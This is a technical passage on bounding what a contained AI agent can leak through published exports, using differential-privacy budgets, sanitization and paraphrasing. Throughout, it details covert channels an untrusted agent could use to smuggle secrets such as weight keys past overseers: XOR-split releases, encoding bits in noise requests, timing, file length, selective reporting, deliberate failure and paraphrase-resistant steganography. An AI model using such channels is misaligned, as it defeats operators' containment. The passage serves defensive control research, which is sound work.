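Release timing shows how much the simple sum can overstate leakage. Suppose the secret shifts each release time by one minute, and the gate adds a normally distributed random adjustment with a standard deviation of one hour. Alpay and Sarıoğlu bound the distance for one such observation by the shift divided by twice the standard deviation, which is 0.0083 here. Adding this over 100 exports gives 0.83. If the adjustments are independent, the true distance is about 0.07, because the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of exports. Differential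 privacy has composition rules that use this slower growth. An agent that can shift a release by a week would leak far more through each export, so the gate also has to limit the shift.

The XOR pair allows a direct comparison of these limits. The pair reveals one bit, so any valid total must be at least one bit.

| What the gate limits for each artifact | Do the limits add? | Total for the XOR pair |
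|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, artifact read alone | No | 0 bits |
| Mutual information, given earlier releases | Yes, exactly | 1 bit |
| Number of permitted forms, after any history | Yes, as an upper limit | 2 bits |
| Maximal leakage, artifact read alone | No | 0 bits |
| Maximal leakage, after any history | Yes, as an upper limit | 1 bit |
| Total variation distance, after any history | Yes, as an upper limit | 1 (the maximum distance) |

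### What happens if the gate ignores history

Tracking the full history takes substantial resources, and some systems cannot do it. For example, a chatbot company may be unable to connect questions that one person asks through separate accounts. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) study this problem for someone who splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts and combines the answers. In their experiments, this approach generally extracted more forbidden knowledge from a filtered model than a standard attempt to break its safeguards did.

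Their measure resembles mutual information but counts only what the questioner learns about forbidden answers, since becoming confident in a harmless answer is no loss. A filter limits this expected leakage to ε for any single response, whatever the question. For k responses the total is then at most

kε + Σ I(response j; responses 1 to j−1 | what the questioner wants to know),

where the sum runs from j = 2 to k and each term counts only the part that bears on forbidden answers. These terms measure how far a response depends on earlier responses in ways that the forbidden answer itself does not explain. They correspond to I(V₁;V₂|S) in the formula for two releases. In the XOR pair, kε is zero and the dependence term is one bit, which accounts for the entire leak.

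The dependence term is zero if the forbidden answer fully determines the model's responses, or if the responses are independent of one another given that answer. The filter's noise adds no dependence because it is drawn separately. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the first condition could hold when the model knows a single true answer and every response is a fixed function of it. This seems reasonable for factual questions put to a model that keeps no memory between conversations.

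It is a poor assumption for an agent that works in one place for months. The agent can store a random bit R and use it again in March. Turning off the randomness in the model's text generation wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could take R from the last digit of an experiment log that the reader has never seen. R would then be fixed for the agent but unpredictable to the reader. The dependence term could be as large as a whole artifact, and the gate couldn't measure it. For a contained agent, the theorem is mainly useful for explaining what goes wrong when a gate ignores history.

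Glukhov and colleagues also calculate how much usefulness is lost to such protection. Their example filter gives the real response with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. To keep the expected leakage of each response below ε, t must be at most ε divided by the most a single response could leak. If blanks are useless, ordinary users get a fraction t of the original value. Suppose one response could leak 10 bits and the operators want at most 10 bits of total leakage over 100 responses. Even with no dependence term, ε is 0.1 bits and t is 0.01, so the filter blanks 99 in 100 responses on average.

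They prove a more general limit for every filter of this kind. What an honest user learns about a subject is at most the sum of ε, the uncertainty about that subject that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer, and what the response reveals about permitted answers. A paper about the facility's secret training method therefore cannot both teach readers much about the method and keep ε small. A paper about protein structures can teach readers any amount about proteins, because the training method reveals little about them.

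Zamani and colleagues derive a bound of the same form. If a release reveals at most ε about private data X, it carries at most H(Y|X) + ε about useful data Y. The H(Y|X) term makes a protected release worth publishing, but it also allows hidden messages. The gate therefore has to count the forms a release can take as well as leakage about named secrets.

### Limits on each agent in a chain

A facility may run several agents in sequence, with one analysing data, another drafting the paper and a third checking it. The operators could try to limit each agent instead of the final artifact. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, argue that such limits cannot guarantee privacy for the chain as a whole. In their model, agent i has a private secret S_i and passes an output O_i to the next agent, and an adversary sees only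 the last output. Each agent satisfies I(O_i;S_i) ≤ ε_i. They prove that the last output reveals at most

2^(N−1) ε₁ + 2^(N−2) ε₂ + … + ε_N

about all N secrets together. With equal limits, this is 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri interpret the doubling as amplification and conclude that leaks by early agents matter most.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. It gives an upper bound, so under its assumptions the limits on each agent bound the chain's output. The doubling comes from how the proof adds terms, and applying the chain rule to each agent's own secret first gives a smaller bound under the same assumptions. Agent i's output reveals at most ε_i about S_i. Given S_i, it can reveal no more about the earlier secrets than the output it received did. Each agent therefore adds at most ε_i, and the total is at most ε₁ + … + ε_N, or 5ε for five agents.

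The experiments do not settle the matter either, because their figures average what each agent's output reveals about its own secret, whereas the theorem concerns what the last output reveals about all the secrets. On medical questions with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Penalising leakage during training cut these figures to 0.06 and 0.14, while the success rate on harmless questions fell by six percentage points.

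Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's warning is justified where the assumptions fail. The proof assumes that the secrets are independent and that later agents learn about earlier secrets only through the output passed along. Agents that share files can easily break the second assumption. Suppose the first agent holds a secret bit B, and both agents can read a random bit R in a shared folder. The first agent passes on B XOR R, which alone reveals nothing about B. The second combines this with R and publishes B. Neither output reveals anything about its own agent's secret, so both agents meet a leakage limit of zero, but the published artifact reveals B. A gate that counted the forms the published artifact could take would count it as at least one bit, however many agents had worked on it.

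## What carries over from differential-privacy budgets, and what does not

Differential privacy is a mathematical theory of how to publish statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one member. As with maximal leakage, the measured leakage is lower when the gate adds noise to an export. Differential privacy also has precise rules for adding up the privacy loss from hundreds of releases. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the 2020 US census, describes how these rules let policymakers treat privacy loss as a resource and control it with a budget. An export gate can use the same rules, but only under conditions that an untrusted agent can easily break.

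### The definition, restated for exports

The standard definition, as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give it, compares two databases that differ in one person's entry. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, changing one person's entry changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%. δ is a small extra allowance for outputs that exceed this limit.

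For exports, payloads take the place of databases and the transcript T takes the place of the output. For any two payloads w and w′,

P(T ∈ S | w) ≤ e^ε P(T ∈ S | w′) + δ.

The outside reader then sees nearly the same distribution of released artifacts whichever payload is inside the facility. The rules for adding up releases still apply after this change. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, note that their conclusions hold for any pair of datasets, neighbouring or not, because the mathematics only involves comparing two distributions.

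The exports version has to cover every pair of payloads. If it covered only 256-bit keys that differ in a single bit, a limit of ε = 1 would allow a difference of 256 nats between keys that differ in every bit, which is more than the 177 nats the whole key contains.

If M payloads are equally likely, the reader's chance of guessing the right one is at most e^ε/M + δ. An ε of 10 therefore makes a 256-bit key easier to guess by at most 10 nats, or 14.4 bits. The δ term does not shrink as the key gets longer. A gate that publishes the whole key one time in a million, and nothing otherwise, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. That risk may be tolerable for one census record but not for the key that protects a model's weights.

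The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two payloads, so it measures how far that output shifts the odds between them. The probability that this loss exceeds ε can be higher than δ, and Saeidian and colleagues warn that people often misread δ as that probability. The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy does guarantee that the probability of the loss exceeding 2ε is at most δ/(1 − e^−ε), which is about 100 times δ when ε is 0.01.

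### Adding up a thousand exports

Under basic composition, the ε values add, as do the δ values. A thousand exports, each with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, have a total ε of 10. Under that bound, a reader who starts with even odds between two payloads could become up to 99.995% sure of the right one.

Advanced composition gives a much smaller total in exchange for a small δ. For k exports with the same ε and δ, and any extra allowance δ̂ above zero, Rogers and colleagues state it as

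total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̂)), with total δ = kδ + δ̂.

For a thousand exports at ε = 0.01 each, with δ̂ = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are 0.10 and 1.66, so the total is about 1.76. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a sharper bound that halves the first term, which lowers the total to 1.71.

The simplest case shows why the second term grows with the square root of the number of exports. Suppose each export publishes the same secret bit, but the gate flips it so often that the true value appears only 50.25% of the time. This method, called randomised response, has ε = 0.01. Each export moves the logarithm of the odds by 0.01, almost as often towards the wrong answer as towards the right one, so most of the movement cancels. After 1,000 exports, the average drift towards the truth is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.32,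 because the spread of independent steps grows with the square root of their number. The advanced rule allows for the drift plus about 5.3 standard deviations, whereas the basic rule allows for all 1,000 steps going the same way.

A reader who goes with the majority of the 1,000 noisy bits is right about 56% of the time. Rogers and colleagues use a theorem that any release with the same ε can be produced by processing one such noisy bit, so no other scheme tells two equally likely payloads apart more reliably. The drift also limits average leakage to at most 0.05 nats of mutual information between the 1,000 exports and the payload, whatever the payload's size.

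The advanced rule gives a much lower total than the basic rule when there are many exports, each with a small ε. For 4,000 exports at ε = 0.01, the basic total is 40 and the advanced total is 3.5, although the basic total is lower for the first 27 exports. At ε = 1, most of the advanced total comes from the drift term, which grows in proportion to the number of exports, so 1,000 exports total 628, compared with 1,000 under the basic rule.

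As with the earlier measures, each export must stay within its limit given everything already published. For example, the second release of the XOR pair has no finite ε once the first is public.

### Rényi accounting

The advanced rule compresses each export into one worst-case number before adding. Rényi accounting adds a different quantity and converts to ε and δ only at the end. The Rényi divergence of order α between two distributions P and Q is

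D_α(P‖Q) = ln E[(P(Y)/Q(Y))^(α−1)] / (α − 1),

where the average is over outputs Y drawn from P. As α approaches 1, this becomes the average privacy loss. As α grows, it gives more weight to rare, large losses and approaches the largest loss possible.

Limits on this divergence add across exports at any fixed order. If they total ρ at order α, the exports satisfy differential privacy with ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), a conversion that Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, use. Whitehouse and colleagues use the fact that an export with a given ε and no δ has a divergence of at most αε²/2. A thousand exports at 0.01 therefore total 0.05α, and the result depends on the order:

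| Order α | Total divergence | Resulting ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 13.9 |
| 17.6 | 0.88 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 5.14 |

An operator who tracks only one order generally has to choose it before the exports begin. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid that choice by limiting all orders at once.

This method also handles normally distributed noise. Such noise has no finite ε when δ is zero, because extreme values can favour one payload by any factor. In the earlier timing example, with a one-minute shift and one-hour noise, a single release has a divergence of 0.00014α. A hundred releases give ε of about 0.89 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

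A related measure, Gaussian differential privacy, describes each release by the distance μ between the means of two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. The combined μ for several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. Each release in the timing example has μ = 1/60, so a hundred have μ = 1/6, which gives the same total variation distance of about 0.07 found earlier.

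### Filters and odometers

Standard composition requires operators to fix the number of exports and their ε values in advance. That doesn't suit a facility where the agent decides what to submit after seeing what the gate approved, and where the operators may want to allocate more of the budget to an important paper.

Rogers and colleagues show that it is unsafe to apply the advanced composition formula afterwards to whatever privacy parameters were used. In their counterexample, an adversary repeats randomised response and stops when the accumulated privacy loss is unusually high. The formula is reliable at any one stage chosen in advance, but this adversary chooses the stage by looking at the results. A contained agent could likewise stop when the published evidence happens to favour its payload most strongly.

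Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this setting. A privacy filter starts with a preset total and stops the releases before the loss can exceed it, except with probability δ. A privacy odometer has no preset total and instead gives a running upper limit on the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these limits are correct. Adding the ε values works for both tools. To get the square-root saving, they had to build a new filter, which needs a budget of about 2.63 to admit the thousand exports.

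Whitehouse and colleagues reduce this to 1.71, the same as if the operators had fixed everything beforehand. Their filter stops before

√(2 ln(1/δ) Σε²) + ½Σε²

exceeds the budget, where the sums include the export awaiting release. The number of exports does not appear in this formula. A budget of 1.71 pays for 1,000 exports at 0.01, or 500 at 0.01 and five at 0.1, because the squares sum to 0.1 in both cases.

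An odometer costs more, since its reports must all hold at once. Rogers and colleagues prove that some extra cost is unavoidable, although it becomes minor when δ is very small. Whitehouse and colleagues offer several designs. Their filter odometer is tightest near one chosen point, while their mixture odometer gives up a little there to do better elsewhere. With both tuned for about 1,000 exports at ε = 0.01, and δ = 10⁻⁶, their formulas give these totals:

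| Exports | Basic sum | Advanced rule, number fixed in advance | Filter odometer | Mixture odometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 3.52 | 4.36 | 3.81 |

Rényi accounting has odometers too. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) describes one that runs several filters with different budgets and reports the smallest budget that the releases have not yet exceeded. With budgets of 1, 2 and 4, for example, it would report a loss just above 1 as 2.

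A facility with a fixed leakage budget needs a filter, because an odometer only tracks the loss and someone else has to act on it.

### Sharper accounting can fail when the agent adapts

A single ε describes an export only crudely. A complete description is a curve that shows, for each rate of false alarms, how often the best possible test would fail to tell two payloads apart. When operators fix the charges in advance, combining these curves gives the smallest valid total. But Regehr and colleagues and, independently, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, prove that the natural filter, which combines the curves of the exports so far and stops at a preset limit, is not valid in general.

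Accounting that describes each export's leakage by a curve over false-alarm rates can fail when the agent has two options for its second export and their curves cross, so that one option reveals more at low false-alarm rates and the other at high rates. Either option would keep the total within the limit if chosen in advance, but the agent can exceed the limit by waiting for the result of the first export and then picking whichever option reveals more given that result. Tran and colleagues find this failure with a kind of noise that is standard in private model training, so it could affect a facility that exports trained models. Rényi divergence at a fixed order avoids the problem because it gives one number per export, and two numbers can always be ranked.

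Regehr and colleagues bound this failure for exports whose two payloads are equally hard to tell apart in either direction. For a budget of (ε, δ), they prove that the actual guarantee is at worst (χ(ε + 1), χδ), where χ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of exports. They do not know whether χ has to grow that fast. They also describe a family of valid filters that track the remaining budget instead of the amount spent. After each export, the new remainder and the charge together must fit within the old remainder. For a small export, one such filter charges about ε², compared with 1.57ε² for an earlier Gaussian filter, so it admits about 50% more exports.

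Taylor and colleagues show that counting what each export actually revealed, instead of the most it could have revealed, can let leakage exceed the limit. In their example, each release publishes the secret with probability at most δ and is otherwise blank. A simple filter checks whether the next release would break the limit with probability above δ. Blank releases add nothing to the total, so the filter keeps allowing more until one publishes the secret, which is certain to happen eventually. Their valid version decides whether to accept the next request before it takes the current output into account.

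*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) compares filters given only the plan fixed at the start, filters also given the noise settings that were used, and filters given the outputs as well. It shows that each additional level of information can allow arbitrarily more releases under the same guarantee, and that letting the filter make random decisions can do the same.

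An export gate can use the middle level, which can be calculated from the gate's own noise settings. It generally cannot use the top level, because the actual privacy loss depends on how likely the same artifact would have been under a different payload. Calculating that loss requires knowing what the agent would have submitted with the other payload.

### The agent is not a trusted curator

In differential privacy, a trusted curator holds the data and adds the noise, while the adversary asks questions from outside. The adversary may use any strategy to choose its questions, but it sees the data only through earlier answers. Both papers by Taylor and colleagues rely on this restriction. Given the published record, the probability of each question is the same whichever database is real, so it cancels out of the privacy loss.

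That cancellation fails for a contained agent that has read the payload. Suppose the agent may request either ε = 0.01 or ε = 0.02 for each export, and outsiders can see which it requested. Each choice can encode one bit of a 256-bit key, so 256 exports can reveal the whole key while the basic total is at most 5.12. The gate therefore has to set its noise levels from a public schedule or from the published record alone.

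The gate also has to supply the randomness, because an agent that claims to have added random noise could have chosen the numbers to encode a message. The agent must not be able to predict the gate's noise, or it could adjust its submission to cancel the noise out. Every attempt has to count towards the total, even if the agent withdraws the result after seeing it. With 100 uncounted attempts, the agent could choose the noisy result that best suits its message.

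These conditions lead to a rule that holds whatever the agent does. The gate must release nearly the same distribution of results for any two artifacts the agent might submit. The payload can affect the transcript only through the agent's submissions, and these hardly affect what is released, so every composition rule above applies. The rule also stops the XOR trick, because the second submission hardly affects the second release, whatever came before it.

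If the gate releases a submission unchanged, there is no finite ε. When one payload always leads to artifact A and another always leads to artifact B, the probability of A is 1 under the first payload and 0 under the second, so the ratio is unbounded. This is true even if A and B are the only permitted forms and the export carries just one bit. The exception is an artifact that does not depend on the payload. If the agent never had access to a key and could not infer anything about it, its papers have ε = 0 with respect to that key, however precise they are.

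Testing cannot easily replace a differential-privacy guarantee. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies AI advisers whose pay depends on an evaluation that their reports might influence. It argues that black-box audits cannot certify that this influence is small when the evaluation has many possible results, but that differential privacy can, because it limits the influence by design. The same reasoning supports building noise into the gate instead of trying to measure the agent's honesty.

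### What the noise does to useful work

Differential privacy works well for statistics because one person has little effect on a large total. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a count with random noise of scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, the average error is 100, which hardly matters if the count is 50,000. But an agent that can submit any count from 0 to 100,000 could encode a message in its choice of number. Hiding that choice at the same ε would require noise with a scale of 10 million.

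According to the same paper, an ε below 1/(10n) is of no use for a database of n people, because the output would be nearly independent of the entire database. An agent's submission is like a database with a single entry, so n is 1. By that measure, any ε below 0.1 produces an artifact that is nearly independent of what the agent wrote.

Adding noise does the most damage to code and proofs, because a random change usually breaks them. Suppose a program has 1,000 permitted forms and the gate either keeps the submitted form or substitutes another at random. At ε = 0.01, the gate can keep the submitted form only about once in 1,000 times. Keeping it 99% of the time requires an ε of 11.5 nats, or 16.6 bits. Counting the permitted forms instead would add only 10 bits to the leakage total and leave the program intact every time.

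Noise is more practical for details that nobody needs exactly, such as the hour of release or the last digits of a measurement. Where several forms are equally useful, such as different orders of release, the gate can itself choose one at random, which reduces ε to zero for that choice without making the artifact less useful.

Operators could instead apply the definition only to particular secrets, but then an export with ε = 0 could still carry a message, like the release that Zamani and colleagues constructed. Extending the definition to every possible message would again require any two submissions to look alike, which would damage code and proofs.

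### A public reference instead of neighbouring datasets

A reply to these objections is to compare the facility's exports with a public reference process instead of comparing payloads with one another. The reference could be a model that has never had access to anything secret and is given the same public brief and the same published history. It assigns a probability Q(T) to each transcript. The requirement is that, for every payload w and every permitted transcript T,

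P(T | w) ≤ e^C Q(T),

where C is the total charge in nats. The reader's chance of guessing a secret from the transcript is then at most e^C times the chance of guessing it from the reference alone.

This removes the need to define neighbouring datasets or list the payloads. An unlikely artifact uses up the allowance whether it contains part of a key or a message nobody thought to look for. This also gives unchanged artifacts a finite charge. If the reference would produce a particular layout one time in 1,000, the charge for releasing it is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. When the reference gives N permitted forms equal probability, the charge is ln N, which is the count of permitted forms from the previous section. With a better reference, the charge is lower for the forms an honest author would usually choose.

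Della Penna uses a similar device. He replaces an adviser's report with one drawn from a "ghost" distribution fixed in advance, runs it through the same evaluation, and measures how far the result moves in total variation distance. He proves that the resulting reference is within a factor of two of the best possible. One would expect this factor from the triangle inequality. If an ideal reference is within distance d of every result, then any two results are within 2d of each other, so a ghost result is within 2d of them all. The equivalent at an export gate would be to pass a harmless artifact through the same sanitization as the real one and compare the outputs. The factor of two makes the choice of reference less critical, but the leakage can still be large.

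The main difficulty is that a public reference model is unlikely to produce either a discovery or a hidden message. A new proof therefore adds a lot to the measured leakage even if it contains nothing hidden. Operators could include expected content in the reference by publishing a detailed brief first, but the brief then counts as an export if its contents depend on the agent's work. To keep a ledger this way, operators would also need a reference whose probabilities they can calculate.

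The square-root saving does not apply to exact artifacts either, because it depends on random losses partly cancelling. An agent whose choices pass through unchanged has no reason to let the losses cancel, so the full leakage counted for each artifact must be added to the total.

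## How much a sanitized artifact can still carry

Sanitization limits what an agent can send by limiting its choices, so an artifact's remaining capacity measures how much choice the agent still has. If the sanitizer adds no randomness, that capacity is the logarithm of the number of forms the artifact can still take.

Suppose the agent submits a chart with 12 bars. The gate reads the height of each bar, rounds it to one of 100 levels and redraws the chart in a house style. Redrawing discards the agent's other drawing choices, so only the heights can carry information. There are 100¹² possible combinations of heights, which gives a capacity of about 80 bits.

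The gate has removed variation in form, the different ways to present the same finding. Because the gate sets the presentation itself, this doesn't require detecting whether the agent is hiding anything. The heights are content, and setting them would require doing the research.

### Schemas, code and numbers

A fixed schema leaves the agent the fewest choices. The agent fills in a form whose fields accept only listed values, and the gate discards everything else. A form for reporting an experiment might have fields for whether the hypothesis held (yes or no), which of eight methods the agent used, which of 16 bands the effect fell into and which of four confidence levels applies. That allows 1,024 different reports, or 10 bits. The schema removes prose and formatting, but it also removes anything the form's designer did not foresee, which probably includes the most interesting discoveries.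 Each optional field can add a bit, because leaving it blank is also a choice, and a single free-text box for comments removes the limit.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents with a boundary of this kind. Programs inside must send structured messages instead of raw byte streams, and a gateway checks every field against a strict schema. Larger blocks of data must match a digest, a short fingerprint computed from their contents. The digest confirms that a file is the one the agent declared, but it does not limit which file the agent declares, so the file still needs sanitizing.

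For source code, the gate can use canonical formatting. It parses the program into a tree of operations, deletes comments and spacing, renames variables in order of appearance and prints the result in one style. Human readers lose the comments and meaningful names. The gate can also sort anything whose order doesn't matter. Sorting a list of 20 imported libraries removes 61 bits, because the agent could have listed them in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

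Formatting a program leaves the agent's choice of algorithm and every constant unchanged. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, can usually take any 32-bit value without making the program worse, so the gate should set it. Formatting also can't make all equivalent programs look the same, because no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing.

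The gate can round numerical data, which removes up to 3.3 bits for each decimal digit dropped. In a table of 1,000 measurements, rounding from six significant digits to three removes about 10,000 bits and leaves nearly as many. An agent that has to pass spot checks can use fewer of the remaining bits. If a reviewer can verify each value to within 1%, the agent could report a true value of 500 as any whole number from 495 to 505, which gives it 3.5 bits per entry. Rounding to the nearest ten would leave at most one bit per entry, but researchers looking for small effects might need the precision this removes.

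Model weights can carry far more data than tables can. Rounding the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to four reduces the limit from 112 billion bits to 28 billion, which is still enough for more than 100 million cryptographic keys. The rounding also usually makes the model less accurate. Reordering the units in a hidden layer of a standard neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does, and a layer of 4,096 units has enough possible orders to carry about 43,000 bits. The gate can sort the units by a fixed rule, but data can still be hidden in the choice among the many slightly different sets of weights that work equally well.

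### Rewriting by a trusted model

Prose has no canonical form, so the gate might give the draft to a trusted model and publish its paraphrase. This replaces the agent's wording and sentence structure but keeps the meaning. The trusted model may drop careful qualifications or introduce errors, though, and it can accidentally preserve a hidden code if it treats an odd word as important.

In an early estimate, Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing could limit the best encoding schemes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, 2023).

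More hidden information survived in a later test. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, Shportko (2026) used a code in which each sentence carries three bits by suggesting one of eight colours. To encode red, a model changed "after months of effort" to "after months of bloodshed and effort". A second model identified the right colour in 95.7% of sentences. After an adversarial paraphrase, it still identified the right colour in 54.8%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Shportko estimates that paraphrasing reduced the hidden information from about 39 bits per kilobyte to about 14.

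At 14 bits per kilobyte, a 50-kilobyte paper could carry 700 bits, more than enough for two cryptographic keys. At 3 bits per kilobyte, it could carry 150. These rates may not be typical of research papers, because Shportko tested only one code on 300 short passages from a novel and used one family of models for encoding, decoding and paraphrasing. A reviewer would also be more likely to question bloodshed in a scientific paper than in a novel.

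A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies text as machine-written. Some watermarks carry a message of several bits, so an agent could use them to hide data in text it exports. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested several schemes with 32-bit messages. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the text, decoders recovered individual bits hardly better than chance. *MirrorMark* (2026) also reports poor recovery after paraphrasing for every method it tested with 36 bits in 400 tokens (words or word fragments).

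Random changes do less damage than paraphrasing. In *MC²Mark* (2026), 16-bit messages survived perfectly when the experimenters replaced 30% of the tokens at random. Other designers put the watermark in the meaning of whole sentences so that it will survive a paraphrase, an approach that *AliMark* (2026) tries to strengthen. Rewriting that preserves the meaning can therefore leave the watermark in place.

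### Doing the work again

The gate can remove all of the agent's wording, formatting and rounding choices by discarding the artifact and reproducing the result independently. The agent submits a claim, such as that one algorithm runs faster than another. Trusted people or a trusted model test the claim without seeing the draft, and the gate publishes only their version, so only the claim itself still comes from the agent.

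The reduction is largest for trained models. Suppose the agent submits a recipe with ten settings, each with eight permitted values, and the gate trains the model with public data and its own random seed. The agent's choices can then carry at most 30 bits, compared with up to 28 billion bits in the rounded weights. The operators have to pay for the training again, and they lose any result they cannot reproduce without the agent's help.

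Reproduction also has to allow for small differences between honest runs. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that running the same language model twice may give different outputs because of floating-point arithmetic, hardware and the way requests are batched. A gate that demanded an exact match would reject honest work. If it accepted small differences but published the agent's copy, the agent could write a message in those differences. Accepting small differences and publishing the trusted copy avoids both problems.

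Under all of these methods, the agent can still choose which true results to report. If it has 100 valid findings and submits ten, there are 17 trillion possible selections, so its choice can carry 44 bits. The gate can reproduce every finding, rewrite every paper and shuffle the order of release without reducing that capacity. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the papers, since they would all be true.

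The outside reader needs some idea of which findings the agent could have chosen. A public list of open problems might be enough. The gate could draw the ten papers at random from the 100, though this would mean publishing less important work. The agent would still influence which 100 results exist, because it can fail on purpose.

### Size, timing and presence

An exported artifact can carry information outside its contents. Zhao and colleagues list call frequency, output size, timing and the presence of an interface as covert channels. To narrow these channels, their gateway pads outputs and controls the pace at which they are released.

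A file's length alone can carry 20 bits if the file can be any size up to a megabyte. If the gate pads every file to the next power of two between a kilobyte and a megabyte, only 11 sizes remain, and the length can carry about 3.5 bits. Padding every file to a megabyte removes this channel for an observer who cannot open the file.

Blank pages at the end of a paper do not hide its length, because the outside reader in this setting opens everything. For published work, the gate has to either fix the length of the real content or include the different lengths when it counts permitted forms.

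Whether a project exports anything also carries information. If 20 projects could each publish a paper this month, the set of projects that do can carry 20 bits, even if every paper has only one permitted form. If readers see only the total number of papers, the 21 possible totals carry at most 4.4 bits. If papers are released on a fixed schedule, the gate could hide empty slots by filling them from a stock of finished papers. This works only while the stock lasts and only if the agent can't influence which paper is released.

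### How far text compresses

Compression measures how much freedom there is in ordinary text. Rinberg and colleagues used arithmetic coding with probabilities from a language model, so likely text gets a shorter code than unlikely text. The code's length almost exactly equals the charge that a public reference model would assign under the accounting described earlier.

Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations with Mistral-7B, a small open model, to an average of 0.18 of their original size. When they fine-tuned adapters for particular topics and used the matching one, the average fell to 0.09. Technical conversations about code improved most, from 0.28 to 0.10. The original size here is the number of tokens multiplied by the bits needed to pick each one from the whole vocabulary, not the file size. On that scale, the common compression program gzip reached only 0.77.

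Specifying one token from Mistral's vocabulary takes about 15 bits, so the ratios correspond to roughly 2.7 and 1.35 bits per token. A thousand-token reply contains about 1,350 bits of choices even under the better model. An agent that controlled all of those choices could send five cryptographic keys in ordinary-looking text.

An average over honest conversations does not limit how much a dishonest agent can leak, because the agent can choose unlikely words that compress badly. The gate can set a limit by rejecting any artifact whose compressed form is longer than, say, 1,350 bits. Fewer than 2¹³⁵¹ artifacts would pass, so no code could carry more than 1,351 bits.

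A small compressed size does not show that an artifact is free of hidden content. Shportko argues that hiding a payload in a text must increase the text's complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce it. But the proof relies on a definition of equal meaning under which a text's meaning determines its wording to within a constant number of bits, so the agent has almost no choice of wording. Real writers make many arbitrary choices, and an agent could use those choices to encode a payload without making the text more complex.

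Shorter writing leaves less room. Rinberg and colleagues asked Opus, a large model from the AI company Anthropic, to solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition and then restate its solutions as briefly as possible. Applied to an average solution of 1,083 tokens, their compression ratios give roughly these sizes:

| What crosses the boundary | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Full solution, with every token equally likely | 18,000 |
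| Full solution, compressed | 1,300 |
| Brief restatement, compressed | 700 |
| Answers to ten yes-or-no questions | 10 |

### The ten-question protocol

The last row comes from a protocol modelled on the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether a particular step is correct. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. If Haiku runs deterministically, a copy can generate the same questions on Opus's side of the boundary, so only the answers, ten bits in total, have to cross it.

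Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this let Haiku solve a problem that it had got wrong and Opus had got right. As a control, Haiku answered its own questions. In a third version, Opus both wrote and answered the questions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
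| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

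With ten bits from Opus, Haiku recovered between 7% and 72% of these problems, but most of that recovery also occurred in the control, where Haiku worked without Opus. On algebra and AIME, Haiku did slightly better in the control. In 31% of the recovered problems, Opus had answered yes to every question, and Haiku corrected its own mistake anyway. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct answer when it replied, which a model working on an open research question would not have.

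In some failures, Haiku checks every step of a solution that started from the wrong setup, and Opus truthfully confirms each one. In others, Haiku is too confused to ask anything useful. On programming problems, it asked about type hints and error handling but never mentioned the real bug. Raising the number of questions to 100 produced only small and inconsistent gains. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about the same research, describes the protocol as not ready for production because it compresses only some responses successfully.

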